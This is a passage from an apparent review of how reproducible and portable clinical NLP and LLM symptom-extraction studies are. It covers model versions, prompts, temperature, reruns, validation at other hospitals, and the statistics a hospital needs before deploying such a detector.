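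Sometimes researchers can't find out which version of a model they used. Chen, Maddali and colleagues reached OpenAI's hosted models through their hospital's own gateway, where they could request "gpt-4o" or "o1" but couldn't see which version they got. This affected seven of their 12 models. They reported running the hosted models in February and March 2025, which narrows down the possible versions.

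Models that researchers download and run themselves are often compressed to save memory. This process, called quantization, can slightly change the answers. Bai and colleagues named the compression format for both of their models. Without that detail, "Llama 3.3-70B" could refer to several different files.

### The prompt and how the team chose it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, tested 12 models on 1,000 short descriptions of why patients had come to clinics in Wuhan, China. They looked for six symptoms, including diarrhoea, vomiting and rash, and used three prompts: a basic instruction ("no-role"), one that described the task and the output format ("zero-shot"), and one that added examples ("few-shot").

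| Model | No-role F1 | Zero-shot F1 | Few-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8b | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Moving from the first prompt to the second raised F1 by 0.22 for the small model and lowered it by 0.11 for the larger one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from prompting were small and that simple instructions may be enough. That may be true on average across models, but a team trying to reproduce one row of the table needs the exact wording of the prompt. The label "zero-shot" doesn't identify which prompt was used, because most researchers apply it to any prompt without examples, which could also describe the no-role prompt.

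Readers also need to know which notes the researchers used to choose the prompt, since tuning it on the test notes would inflate the score. Zhang and colleagues refined their prompt on 50 descriptions outside the test set. Chen, Maddali and colleagues used ten notes outside the test set and revised their prompts until GPT-4o answered every question about those notes correctly. They then gave the same prompts to all 12 models, which they acknowledge favours OpenAI's models. A reader who saw only the final prompts might mistake some of that advantage for a better ability to interpret clinical notes.

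*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* systematically reviewed 31 studies of LLMs as aids to the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. Of these studies, 23 described the prompt in enough detail to reproduce it, but only three fully reported settings such as temperature. The studies were about treatment advice, so the proportions may differ for symptom extraction.

### Temperature zero and repeated runs

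Researchers who want stable answers from an LLM usually set its temperature to zero, but this isn't always possible. OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1.0 for the hosted reasoning models in Chen and Maddali's study. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' identities from notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting altogether.

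A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested models that choose clinical orders. On a single local machine that handled one request at a time, 20 repeats always gave the same text. When the researchers added other traffic, four of 12 test conditions produced more than one version. A busy server processes requests in groups, which changes the order of some calculations and therefore how the computer rounds the results. The differences in wording did not change the clinical order.

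Other evidence suggests that short answers vary less than long ones. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared the full text of answers and found that exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model. Chen, Maddali and colleagues needed only "yes" or "no" answers and ran every question ten times. Agreement was close to 100% for models at temperature zero and 93% to 100% for reasoning models at 1.0. Random variation may be a fairly small problem for a simple symptom label, but researchers need to repeat at least some runs to find out.

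Some providers let users set a random seed, and OpenAI also returns a "fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind an answer. These are of limited help. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers LLMs for extracting clinical information, describes experiments in which answers with the same fingerprint differed.

### Turning the answer into data

A program has to convert a model's text reply into labels. Zhang and colleagues asked for a structured list of symptoms and treated any reply that their program could not read as "no symptoms". This rule is defensible, but it makes formatting errors look like missed symptoms. With the no-role prompt, Llama2-Chinese-7b had an F1 of 0.00 and a balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and specificity) of 0.50, the same scores as a model that never reports a symptom. It may have failed to understand the descriptions, or understood some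 of them and replied in the wrong format. Readers can't tell which, because the main article does not give the number of unreadable replies. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the share of replies that a program can read and the consistency between runs.

Readable answers can also be ambiguous. When Chen, Maddali and colleagues asked two models to name the type of lung disease, some replies listed several. The researchers recorded "unclassifiable" if it appeared anywhere in the reply, and otherwise the first disease listed. They would therefore record "idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, unclassifiable" as unclassifiable, while a team that always took the first item would record idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis.

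### Three recent studies compared

| | Hier and colleagues | Chen, Maddali and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dated version of GPT-5.2; identifier for the local Llama model | Exact version for five of 12 models | Family and size, with 4-bit compression |
| Prompt development | Fixed prompt, with alternatives tested on ten notes | Ten separate notes | 50 separate descriptions |
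| Temperature | 0 | 0 for seven models, 1.0 for five | 0.2 |
| Repeated runs | Ten-note test of other prompts and temperatures | Ten runs of every question | None in the main article |
| Conversion to labels | Required output structure | Yes or no; stated rule for lists of diseases | Unreadable replies count as no symptoms |

All three teams describe their methods in much more detail than "we used an LLM", but they leave out different things. Hier and colleagues published the full prompt and the definition of every symptom, so another hospital could follow their method fairly closely on its own notes. Chen, Maddali and colleagues have the best evidence on consistency but could not identify most of their hosted models.

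Zhang and colleagues give the build number of their copy of Windows, but the main article doesn't give the version of Ollama, the program that ran the models. It also refers to one model as Llama3.1-8b in the text and Llama3-8b in the results table, which are two different models. Without repeated runs, small differences in scores are hard to interpret. The best model scored 0.89 and another Qwen3 model scored 0.87, but at a temperature of 0.2, a second run might have reversed their order.

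### When the model is gone

Providers eventually withdraw old hosted models, and after that nobody outside the company can repeat a run that used them, even with a perfect description. Ten of the 12 models in Chen and Maddali's study were hosted, including an experimental build of Gemini 2.0 Pro that was the only version available at the time. The other two, both from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, are files that anyone can download. The researchers gave the identifier of each file, so other teams can use exactly the same models as long as somebody keeps a copy.

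For hosted models, the best remaining option is to save the answers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers archive the raw outputs and report the model version, settings and date. Once the model is no longer available, others can still use the archived answers to check the scoring and try different rules for unreadable replies, but they can't find out how the model would have handled a different note.

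### What shared code does not supply

Published code would settle many of the questions above, such as how far a negation extends or whether the program treats "abnormalities" as containing a forbidden word. But when the notes are private, outsiders can run the program but can't check its published score.

Parts of the system may be missing too. A trained model consists of code and the numerical weights learned from the notes, and hospitals may be reluctant to release the weights because a model can memorise pieces of its training text. Someone with only the code would have to train a new model on other notes, which would be a replication rather than a reproduction. The code may also rely on local conventions, such as a heading that only one hospital uses.

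Without releasing the notes, researchers can still release other data, such as a table with a random number for each note, the human label and the system's answer. Anyone could then recalculate recall, precision and their confidence intervals, as well as kappa if the table included each labeller's original answers. They could not check whether the labels were right. For very rare symptoms, a hospital might still need to consider whether the table could identify someone.

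Synthetic notes are another option. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioural health records, uses notes written by GPT-4o to develop a prompt and notes written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test it. If researchers published a set like this with the expected answers, a second team could confirm that it had installed the system correctly. However, a good score on synthetic notes would be weak evidence of how the system would do on real ones, which may well be less consistent. Chen, Maddali and colleagues found that their models did worst on whether a patient's respiratory symptoms had progressed, partly because many notes recorded a worse cough in one section and "clinically stable" in another.

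An outside team can also send its code to the hospital and have staff there run it on the original notes. Kersloot and colleagues suggest a related approach for data that researchers can't publish, in which several institutions train a model together without sharing their records. Either way, the hospital has to keep the original notes, labels and list of test patients, and someone there needs time to help.

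## What happens when a system is rerun or moved to another hospital?

The reviews described so far judged studies by reading the papers. Fewer researchers have rerun the software, either on the original data or at another hospital.

### Reruns on the same data

The largest collection of reruns covers NLP in general and dates from before researchers prompted LLMs to read clinical notes. Belz and colleagues compared 549 scores from 34 pairs of papers, where the later paper in each pair tried to repeat the earlier work under the same conditions.

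| Result of the rerun | Scores |
|---|---|
| No score (for example, because the code did not work) | 36 |
| Same score | 77 |
| Better score | 178 |
| Worse score | 258 |

Of the 513 reruns that produced a score, 15% matched the original exactly. (The paper's figure of 14.03% is 77 out of all 549 reruns.) About two-fifths of the scores that differed were within 1% of the original, but about a quarter were off by more than 5%, which is enough to change which of two systems looks better.

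Results often depended to a surprising degree on small settings, such as the frequency below which the program treated a word as rare, how it broke ties and whether it ignored capital letters. Teams often discovered this when a paper omitted a setting and they had to try several values. Belz and colleagues could not explain why reruns gave worse results more often than better ones. One plausible reason is that researchers tend to publish their best run, which a repeat is unlikely to match.

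Access to the code and data helps but doesn't guarantee the same results. The same review describes a study in which Wieling's team picked ten papers with available code and data and had a master's student rerun them with an eight-hour limit. Of 120 scores, 60 matched exactly, 34 differed and 26 runs failed. This study probably supplied most of the 77 exact matches in the whole collection.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failed reproduction. Four teams separately repeated a study of automatic essay scoring and found similarly large deviations from the published scores, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

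In clinical NLP, the closest equivalent is a small test by Névéol, Grouin and colleagues (2016), in *Replicability of Research in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. They reran systems from a competition to assign diagnosis codes to French medical text. Three of the seven competing teams shared their software, and two more were interested but lacked the time to prepare it. Four analysts spent up to a working day on each system they tried.

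Analysts reproduced two systems' results exactly. The third system's F-measure differed by 0.02, which was statistically significant. Only one of the three analysts who tried this system got any results. Another ran out of memory, and the third could not run it at all. Another system needed a newer version of Java than one analyst had, and the analyst had to search the program's files to find out which version was required.

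This was a fairly easy test because the teams had volunteered, their software was only weeks old, and the analysts had the same data and scoring program. Névéol and colleagues also checked 11 of their own machine-learning papers and found that they had given software version numbers only 9% of the time.

*Can reproducibility be improved in clinical natural language processing?* (2021) checked seven NLP toolkits for 40 features that should make reruns easier, but it did not rerun any results. The best toolkit had 26 of them, while cTAKES, the program that McMurry's team used to pick notes, had 18. These scores measure how well each toolkit supports a rerun, but a study that used the best one could still fail to reproduce.

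No outside team seems to have published a comparable rerun of a symptom-detection study on its original notes, unsurprisingly, since researchers rarely release what a rerun would need. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text* reviewed 15 studies that used NLP to fill disease registries. One shared its data, seven shared their code and two released their rules or trained models.

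### How often researchers test elsewhere

External validation is easier to arrange because the notes can stay where they are, but 88% of the studies that Kersloot and colleagues reviewed had none. Some of the nine that did were externally validated only in a loose sense. According to the review, two used a second hospital, one used a different provider, and six used additional datasets, several of them public.

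Most researchers who claimed that their system would generalise hadn't tested it externally, though they were more likely to have done so than those who made no such claim (22% against 7%). One team, for example, described its Spanish system as easily portable to other languages after testing it only on held-out Spanish text. A more recent review by Rahman and colleagues also found that most models had been tested only internally.

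### An LLM in Boston and Indiana

The clearest test of moving an LLM to new hospitals is the respiratory symptom study by McMurry and colleagues, which used the same GPT-4 model and prompt in Indiana as in Boston.

| | Boston | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Source of notes | One children's hospital | 21 emergency departments |
| Patients' ages | 21 or younger | Any age |
| Test notes | 202 | 308 |
| Labellers | Boston experts | Indiana experts |
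| F1 of GPT-4 | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| F1 of diagnosis codes | 45.1% | 26.9% |

Each site kept its own notes, so two reviewers in Indiana labelled the Indiana notes. GPT-4 outperformed the codes on every symptom at both sites. This is a good result, particularly because the patients' ages, the hospitals and the labellers all differed between the sites.

The rise in F1 from 91.4% to 94.0% doesn't show that GPT-4 reads Indiana notes better, because F1 depends partly on prevalence and the researchers had used cTAKES to enrich the samples at both sites. This selection may also have made the test easier. If cTAKES missed an unusual description of breathlessness, the note was less likely to enter the sample, so the test included fewer such descriptions than GPT-4 would encounter in ordinary use.

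The main article also combines the results from the 21 Indiana departments, which contributed about 15 notes each on average. A department with unusual notes could have had much worse results without noticeably changing the total. In Boston, GPT-3.5 scored 90.0%, Mixtral 83.5% and Llama 2 81.7%, but the team tested only GPT-4 in Indiana.

### A long-COVID pipeline at eleven health systems

*Extracting Post-Acute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection Symptoms from Clinical Notes* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an older type of system at more sites. (This is a different team from Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, who studied heart and lung symptoms.) The software searches notes for terms from a dictionary covering 25 categories of long-COVID symptoms. A BERT model then decides whether the patient currently has each symptom.

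They trained the model on a public dataset and 30 notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They tested it on 30 other Weill Cornell notes and on 100 notes from ten other US health systems, ten from each.

| | Weill Cornell | Ten other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom mentions | 953 | 1,886 |
| Precision | about 0.90 (calculated from recall and F1) | 0.74 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 in the abstract, 0.745 in the results |

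The two external F1 scores probably come from the same results averaged in different ways, since calculating F1 from the average precision and recall gives 0.76. By either score, the model performed worse than in New York because its precision fell. It found about the same share of current symptoms, but more often counted symptoms the patient did not currently have.

The team's error analysis fits this. Some notes had "negative for" followed by a long list of symptoms with wide gaps between them, and the model marked many of the listed symptoms as present. It also often treated symptoms after "history of" as current.

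The true fall in F1 may be smaller than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.77 to 0.88 in New York and 0.70 to 0.80 elsewhere). The team had also used the New York test notes to choose among three BERT models, so the 0.82 is slightly inflated. One of the rejected models scored 0.78 at the other sites, although the models did not differ significantly there.

A potentially larger problem is that two of the developers labelled only the mentions that the software had already found. If a clinician wrote "wiped out" and the dictionary had no such phrase, the miss would not lower the recall. The recall of 0.78 therefore describes only the second step, as Bai, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared the dictionary with GPT-4 on 20 New York notes. Between them, the two found 706 correct mentions, of which the dictionary found 640 (91%). But this comparison leaves out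 symptoms that both missed, and it did not cover the other ten health systems.

The team also ran the software on 47,654 notes and found that the most common symptoms were similar at all 11 sites, which they took as evidence of consistency. The similarity is weak evidence of accuracy, because software that made the same mistakes everywhere would also produce similar rankings.

### Moving hand-written rules

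*The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability* (Ferraro, Ye and colleagues, 2017) is an older study, but it is better designed to show why a system does worse elsewhere. Two teams, one at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the other at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, wrote rules for 70 signs and symptoms of influenza. Each team used the same underlying program and 200 notes from its own site, and the teams could not communicate. The researchers then tested each set of rules on 200 new notes from each site.

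| Notes | Utah rules | Pittsburgh rules |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Recall 0.71, precision 0.75 | Recall 0.67, precision 0.79 |
| Pittsburgh | Recall 0.53, precision 0.80 | Recall 0.73, precision 0.80 |

The Pittsburgh rules had the same F1 on Utah notes as the local rules (0.73), but the Utah rules missed nearly half of the findings in Pittsburgh notes. The Pittsburgh notes can't have been unusually difficult, because the local rules had a recall of 0.73 on them.

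The researchers traced much of the problem to section headings. The Utah developer had written rules for about 150 variants of the headings in local notes. Pittsburgh's notes had 15 types of heading, and the Utah rules matched none of them, so the program skipped large parts of each note. The Utah rules also depended more on the words around a symptom, while the Pittsburgh rules often matched only the symptom itself.

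Liu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An open natural language processing (NLP) framework for EHR-based clinical research*, found larger drops in F1 with rules for 20 signs and symptoms of COVID-19. F1 was 0.88 at the Mayo Clinic, where they developed the rules, but 0.75 on notes from the University of Minnesota and 0.70 on notes from the University of Kentucky. After they added rules to fix errors on the outside notes, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.77. This second test included the notes they had used to write the new rules, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other notes.

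The labels were also less reliable for the outside notes. Two Mayo annotators labelled all the notes but had trained only on those from Mayo, and the others took four months to collect. Their agreement, measured as F1, was 0.69 for Mayo, 0.52 for Minnesota and 0.37 for Kentucky. For breathlessness in the Kentucky notes, it was only 0.24. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion, but it's unclear how much of the fall in performance comes from the rules and how much from the labels. There were also only 20 notes from Kentucky and 36 from Minnesota.

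Some rule-based or older systems perform well when moved to another hospital. The symptom tool in *COVID-19 SignSym*, adapted from a general clinical program, had an F-measure of 0.91 at the University of Kansas Medical Center and 0.94 at Johns Hopkins Hospital. These scores are based on a list of symptoms for each patient, which is a more lenient test than scoring every mention.

### What causes the loss?

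Poor description in a paper can explain little of the drops in performance above, because the researchers ran the original software on the new notes and didn't have to guess how far a negation extended or which dictionary to use. Missing details matter much more when an outside team rebuilds a system from the paper, but hardly any studies have directly tested such rebuilds for symptom detection.

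Even the original software can score lower at a new hospital if a symptom is vaguely defined, because the people there may label different things. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how much this matters. The researchers built a dictionary of long-COVID symptoms at the Mayo Clinic, where it matched 1,061 of the 1,067 mentions that a person had labelled in test notes. Five other institutions then labelled ten notes each. The dictionary covered 384 of their 511 mentions (75%), ranging from 61% to 89% by site.

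| Reason for the 127 missed mentions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for a symptom already in the dictionary | 74 | 58% |
| Something the dictionary was not designed to find | 39 | 31% |
| Labelling error | 14 | 11% |

More than half of the misses therefore come from real differences in wording. The rest come from differences in what people at each site thought they should label. Some labelled only the section of a note about long COVID, while others labelled the whole note. At one site, labellers included scan findings and lung conditions such as a collapsed lung, which were not on Mayo's list of symptoms. A clearer shared definition would probably have prevented some of these mismatches, but not all, because doctors had not yet agreed on what long COVID included. The shares are also rough, because a single very long note produced nine of the 39 mentions of new things.

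Wording and layout often differ between hospitals. Ferraro and colleagues found that wording differed significantly between their two sites for 49 of the 70 influenza findings. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* looked at how clinicians record patients' ability to manage daily activities. Two institutions relied heavily on standard assessment forms, which they used in different ways, and a third showed no sign of using them. Rules written for one form would extract little at a hospital that doesn't use it.

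The effect of differences between patients is harder to isolate. In the large sample from the long-COVID study, the average age was between 18 and 25 at five of the ten outside health systems and 57 at Weill Cornell. Younger patients may have different symptoms, and their doctors may describe them differently, but the study doesn't report accuracy by age. Precision can also fall at a new site simply because the symptom is rarer there.

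### A design that would separate the causes

Suppose a second hospital rebuilds the invented breathlessness detector from the published paper and gets a recall of 0.70 instead of 0.90. Changing one thing at a time would show what caused the 0.20 drop. The figures below are also invented.

| Detector | Notes | Labellers | Recall | Likely cause of the fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
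| Original | First hospital | First team | 0.90 | |
| Rebuilt | First hospital | First team | 0.85 | Missing details in the paper |
| Rebuilt | Second hospital | First team | 0.76 | Different patients and notes |
| Rebuilt | Second hospital | Second team | 0.70 | Different labelling |

The researchers should also run the original detector at the second hospital, because a missing setting may matter more on unfamiliar notes. If the detector is a trained model, the first team should retrain its own version a few times to see how much recall varies by chance.

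To separate the effects of patient differences from those of note style, the researchers could compare results within the same type of note and age group. They could also change the layout of the notes or how the program handles it. For example, users of the program in Ferraro and colleagues' study can switch off the rules for section headings. Running the Utah rules in Pittsburgh with the heading rules off would have shown how much of the lost recall the heading rules caused.

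That study already has two important parts of this design. Each system ran at both sites, and the same four nurses from an outside service labelled all the test notes after training on examples from both. Their agreement was the same for each site (a kappa of 0.81), so inconsistent labelling probably doesn't explain the Utah rules' poor recall in Pittsburgh. But because both teams had the original software, the study can't measure the effect of a poor description.

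The full design would take a lot of work. Researchers would need roughly 680 true cases at each of the two hospitals to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.85 between them. Comparing two detectors on the same notes usually takes fewer cases. The first team's labellers would also need permission to read the second hospital's notes, or would have to train outside labellers who have it.

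### Do LLMs make local rebuilding unnecessary?

The Boston and Indiana study suggests that LLMs sometimes work well when moved to another hospital. GPT-4 did well in Indiana even though nobody wrote new rules or trained a model for that site. LLMs are also plausibly less sensitive to some things that caused trouble for older systems, such as unfamiliar headings, unusual spacing and new ways to describe a known symptom.

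However, McMurry and colleagues compared GPT-4 with diagnosis codes, which are a weak baseline for finding symptoms, and not with an older NLP system that had also moved from Boston to Indiana. A trained classifier or a good set of rules might have transferred well too, as the Pittsburgh rules did. The study covers familiar symptoms in emergency notes about patients with COVID-19, and the team says others still need to test primary care and other kinds of symptoms.

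Choosing an LLM can also require local work. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared open models on notes from a hospital in Calgary, using an existing chart review of 10,659 adults as the reference standard. The study covers patients' other medical conditions rather than symptoms, and only one hospital, so it doesn't measure what happens when a system moves. It does show how differently models can perform on notes they have not seen before.

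| Model | Mean sensitivity | Mean positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, found nearly every recorded condition, but about 60% of its positive answers were wrong. Results varied considerably between conditions, in ways that differed from model to model. A hospital that picked a model by sensitivity alone could easily choose the wrong one, and it would need its own labelled notes to detect the mistake.

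## What can a hospital not decide when these details are missing?

Suppose a hospital reads about the invented breathlessness detector, which has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and wants to use it in its general clinic, where 2% of notes record breathlessness. If the paper leaves out a detail the hospital needs, the hospital can usually still decide, but it has to guess the missing detail or pay to measure it.

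### Counting patients or caring for them

The hospital might want to count breathless patients for a research project, or find them so a nurse can phone them. The same errors have different consequences for each use.

In 10,000 clinic notes the detector would flag 670, or 6.7%, so a researcher who published that figure would overstate the problem more than threefold. A standard correction fixes this if the researcher knows the detector's recall and specificity:

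true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a tool with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6.7% of patients, the estimated true share with the symptom is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 2%. When a symptom is uncommon, a small change in specificity changes this estimate a lot. With the same 6.7% flagged, a specificity of 0.94 would give 0.8%, and 0.96 would give 3.1%. If the paper omits specificity, the researcher can't make the correction. If recall differs between two groups of patients, comparing them requires separate figures for each group.

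A corrected average does not help the nurse phone the patients whose notes are among the 20 that the detector misses. These patients still get their usual care if clinicians read every note, but they could be worse off than before the hospital installed the software if staff come to assume that an unflagged patient is fine. False alarms may matter less here than in research, because the nurse can check each alert.

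### Does it suit these patients?

The hospital would first compare its own patients and notes with those in the paper, but it often can't because these details are missing. Kayira and colleagues reviewed 226 studies in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (2026) and found that 110 gave no information about the patients. In 150, the researchers did not say what type of clinical note they used or described it only vaguely, as in "oncology notes".

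A detector trained on emergency notes, which may describe breathing in detail, might miss a brief "puffed on stairs" in a clinic note. It would probably miss symptoms most often in the patients who least resemble those it was trained on, and so lead to uneven care. Few papers help a hospital anticipate this. Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies of all kinds of machine learning and found that 105 did not address differences in performance between demographic groups, while eight addressed them fully.

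The hospital also needs the annotation guideline. If the original labellers counted past episodes, the nurse would phone people who were breathless two years ago, and those alerts would have counted as correct in the published precision.

### Which threshold should it use?

If the detector scores each note from 0 to 1, the hospital has to choose the score at which the nurse gets an alert. Suppose the hospital considers a missed case 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review. For a note with probability p of being a true case, the expected harm, measured in unnecessary reviews, is 20p without an alert and 1 − p with one. An alert is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5%).

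It would be natural to set the threshold at 0.05, but this could be a serious mistake. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities in the paper's test set, where 30% of notes were positive. To convert a score to the clinic's prevalence, the hospital has to multiply its odds by the ratio of the two prevalence odds:

(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 0.048

With a threshold of 0.05, the nurse would then review notes whose chance of being real cases in the clinic is as low as about 0.25%. A score of 0.50 corresponds to about 4.5%, so the right threshold is close to 0.50. This assumes that positive notes look much the same in both places, and that negative notes do too.

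To choose a threshold, a hospital needs to know how common the symptom was in the data behind the scores and whether the scores behave like probabilities. Results at several thresholds would also help. With only one F1 score, the hospital would have to guess, and it could miss patients by setting the threshold too high or waste nurses' time by setting it too low.

Some LLM systems return only "yes" or "no". A hospital using one can change the balance between missed symptoms and false alarms only by rewording the prompt, and it needs labelled notes to measure the effect.

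### How many false alerts will staff face?

Suppose the clinic produces 10,000 notes a month and the nurse spends three minutes on each alert.

| Basis for the estimate | True alerts | False alerts | Nurse's time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published precision (0.885) | 180 | 23 | 10 hours |
| Specificity of 0.95 at 2% prevalence | 180 | 490 | 34 hours |
| Specificity of 0.99 at 2% prevalence | 180 | 98 | 14 hours |

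A manager who relied on the published precision would set aside ten hours for work that could take most of a working week. Overloaded staff may start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly and miss some of the 180 real cases.

Knowing the specificity and the prevalence in the clinic would prevent this. Kayira and colleagues found that 155 of the 226 cancer studies reported recall, but only 30 reported specificity.

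### How large must the local test be?

To measure recall in its own clinic, the hospital needs people to label a sample of notes. The usual formula for the number of positive notes is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected recall, d is the acceptable margin of error and z is again 1.96. This is the textbook confidence interval from earlier, rearranged to give n. For a recall of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 139.

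All 139 notes must record breathlessness. Nobody knows in advance which notes do, so the hospital has to divide 139 by the prevalence to find out how many notes to label.

| Expected recall | Margin | Positive notes | Notes to label at 30% prevalence | Notes to label at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | ±0.05 | 139 | about 460 | about 6,950 |
| 0.90 | ±0.10 | 35 | about 120 | about 1,750 |
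| Unknown | ±0.05 | 385 | about 1,280 | about 19,250 |

At two minutes a note, one person would need about 15 hours to label 460 notes and about 230 hours to label 6,950. A hospital that used the paper's prevalence instead of its own clinic's would label 460 notes and find about nine positive ones, which is too few to estimate recall well.

The bottom row applies when a paper doesn't report recall. The hospital then has to plan for a recall of 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, to be sure of its margin. A reported recall of 0.90 is only a planning figure, because recall at the hospital may differ. If it is 0.75 there, the margin from 139 positive notes will be about 0.07, which is probably acceptable.

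Even the larger research tests would often be too small to measure recall precisely for an uncommon symptom. The median test set in Kayira and colleagues' review was 300 documents. At 2% prevalence, a set that size would contain about six positive notes. If the detector found five of them, the 95% Wilson interval for recall would run from 0.44 to 0.97.

The formula also assumes independent cases, so it works best with one note per patient. A hospital that wants the same margin for one group of patients needs 139 positive notes from that group. If the group supplies a tenth of all notes, a simple random sample would need about 69,500 notes. Sampling the group separately would reduce this to 6,950, assuming the same prevalence.

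### Why not just check the alerts?

If the hospital labels only the 670 flagged notes, which the nurse is reading anyway, it gets a good estimate of precision (180 / 670, or 0.27) but a useless estimate of recall. The detector found every true case in this sample, so its recall appears to be 100%, even though it missed 20 notes among the 9,330 that nobody opened. Statisticians call this verification bias.

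Checking a random sample of the unflagged notes removes the bias, but a small sample gives very uncertain results. If staff read 500 of the 9,330 unflagged notes, they should expect to find about one missed case, and each one they find represents about 19 across all 9,330.

| Missed cases found in 500 unflagged notes | Estimated recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.83 |

There is about a one in three chance that they find none. To estimate recall to within 0.05, the hospital would need to label roughly 5,800 unflagged notes even if it already knew the precision exactly, so this approach saves little labelling.

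If the missed cases cluster just below the threshold, sampling more heavily there is more efficient, as long as the hospital then weights each note to correct for the uneven sampling. The hospital could also search the unflagged notes for a broad list of breathing words, but this would overlook unusual wording, which the detector is also likely to miss.

### What to monitor, and when to stop

Suppose the detector passes its test and the clinic later adopts a new note template. The detector can't read one section of the template, so its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

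The share of notes flagged is the easiest thing to watch, but it would barely change if true alerts fell from 180 to 120 a month, because most alerts are false. With about 490 false alerts in either case, the share would fall from 6.7% to 6.1%. Random variation alone could put it anywhere between about 6.0% and 7.4% in a month, using limits of three standard errors.

Precision is more informative here because it would fall from 0.27 to 0.20, and the nurse's decisions already supply the data. However, precision also falls when fewer patients are breathless, for example after a winter flu season. To tell these explanations apart, the hospital has to keep labelling samples of unflagged notes. It should also record changes in templates, the mix of note types, the model version and the number of unreadable replies, and check recall separately for its main patient groups.

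A good paper would help the hospital find problems with the detector. An error analysis might show that the detector depends on section headings, and results by note type would give the hospital a baseline for comparison. Papers seldom go further. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*, the review of 15 disease-registry studies, found no proposals for continuing improvement or maintenance.

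The nurse's decisions are also worth keeping so that they can be compared with the software's. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on health AI, describes a US Medicare pilot in which software screens requests for treatment approval. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Screening requests is a very different task from finding symptoms, but the gap was visible only because both decisions were recorded.

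Before a hospital starts using a detector, it should decide what results would make it stop, because the evidence will often be ambiguous. Suppose it sets a minimum recall of 0.80, and a later check shows that the detector found 26 of 35 cases. Recall is then 0.74, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.86. Because the interval includes 0.80, the detector may have fallen below the minimum, or the low figure may be due to chance. If the detector is used in patient care, it seems sensible to pause the alerts, or at least to have staff read the unflagged notes, while a larger test is done. A research team could keep the software running and withhold its results until the test is finished.

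A hospital should test again whenever the model changes. If neither the paper nor the supplier identifies the version, the hospital may not find out about a change until the new model has missed patients.

### How many systems get this far?

Three reviews give very different answers, largely because they define use differently.

| Review | Systems reviewed | What counts as use | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
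| Kayira and colleagues | NLP for cancer patients' notes | A pilot or routine use in clinical practice | 2 of 226 |
| *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text* | NLP for disease registries | Filling a real registry | 5 of 15 |
| Zaidi and colleagues | All machine learning in palliative care | Prospective deployment, real-time integration or evaluation within clinical work | 21 of 121 |

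One of the two cancer systems was a pilot, and the other had only just entered clinical use. None of the 226 studies measured whether a system improved care, although 25 compared a system with current practice and reported benefits such as faster data collection.

The registry figure is higher partly because the reviewers looked only for studies that aimed to fill a registry. Filling registries is mainly a research use, and the standard to beat is human data collectors, who the review says are only 72% to 95% accurate. But a system can be in use without having been tested thoroughly. Three of the five systems in use had no external validation, and the review lists no performance figure for one of them, which fills a Canadian registry of kidney disease. The other two of the five had been tested on data from a later period.

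The palliative-care figure is the least informative about reading notes. According to the review's study lists, none of the 16 studies that mainly used NLP or text mining reached the deployment tier, and 18 of the 20 symptom studies did not reach it either. The review lists six deployed systems under "communication and natural language processing", but none is among the 16. Several of the six used a prediction to prompt conversations about end-of-life care.

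All three reviews count published studies. Hospitals may be using commercial products that nobody has written up, so the number of systems in use is probably higher.

### What must a supplier disclose?

In the United States, the main rule requiring suppliers to provide details that a hospital can't find in a paper is about to end.

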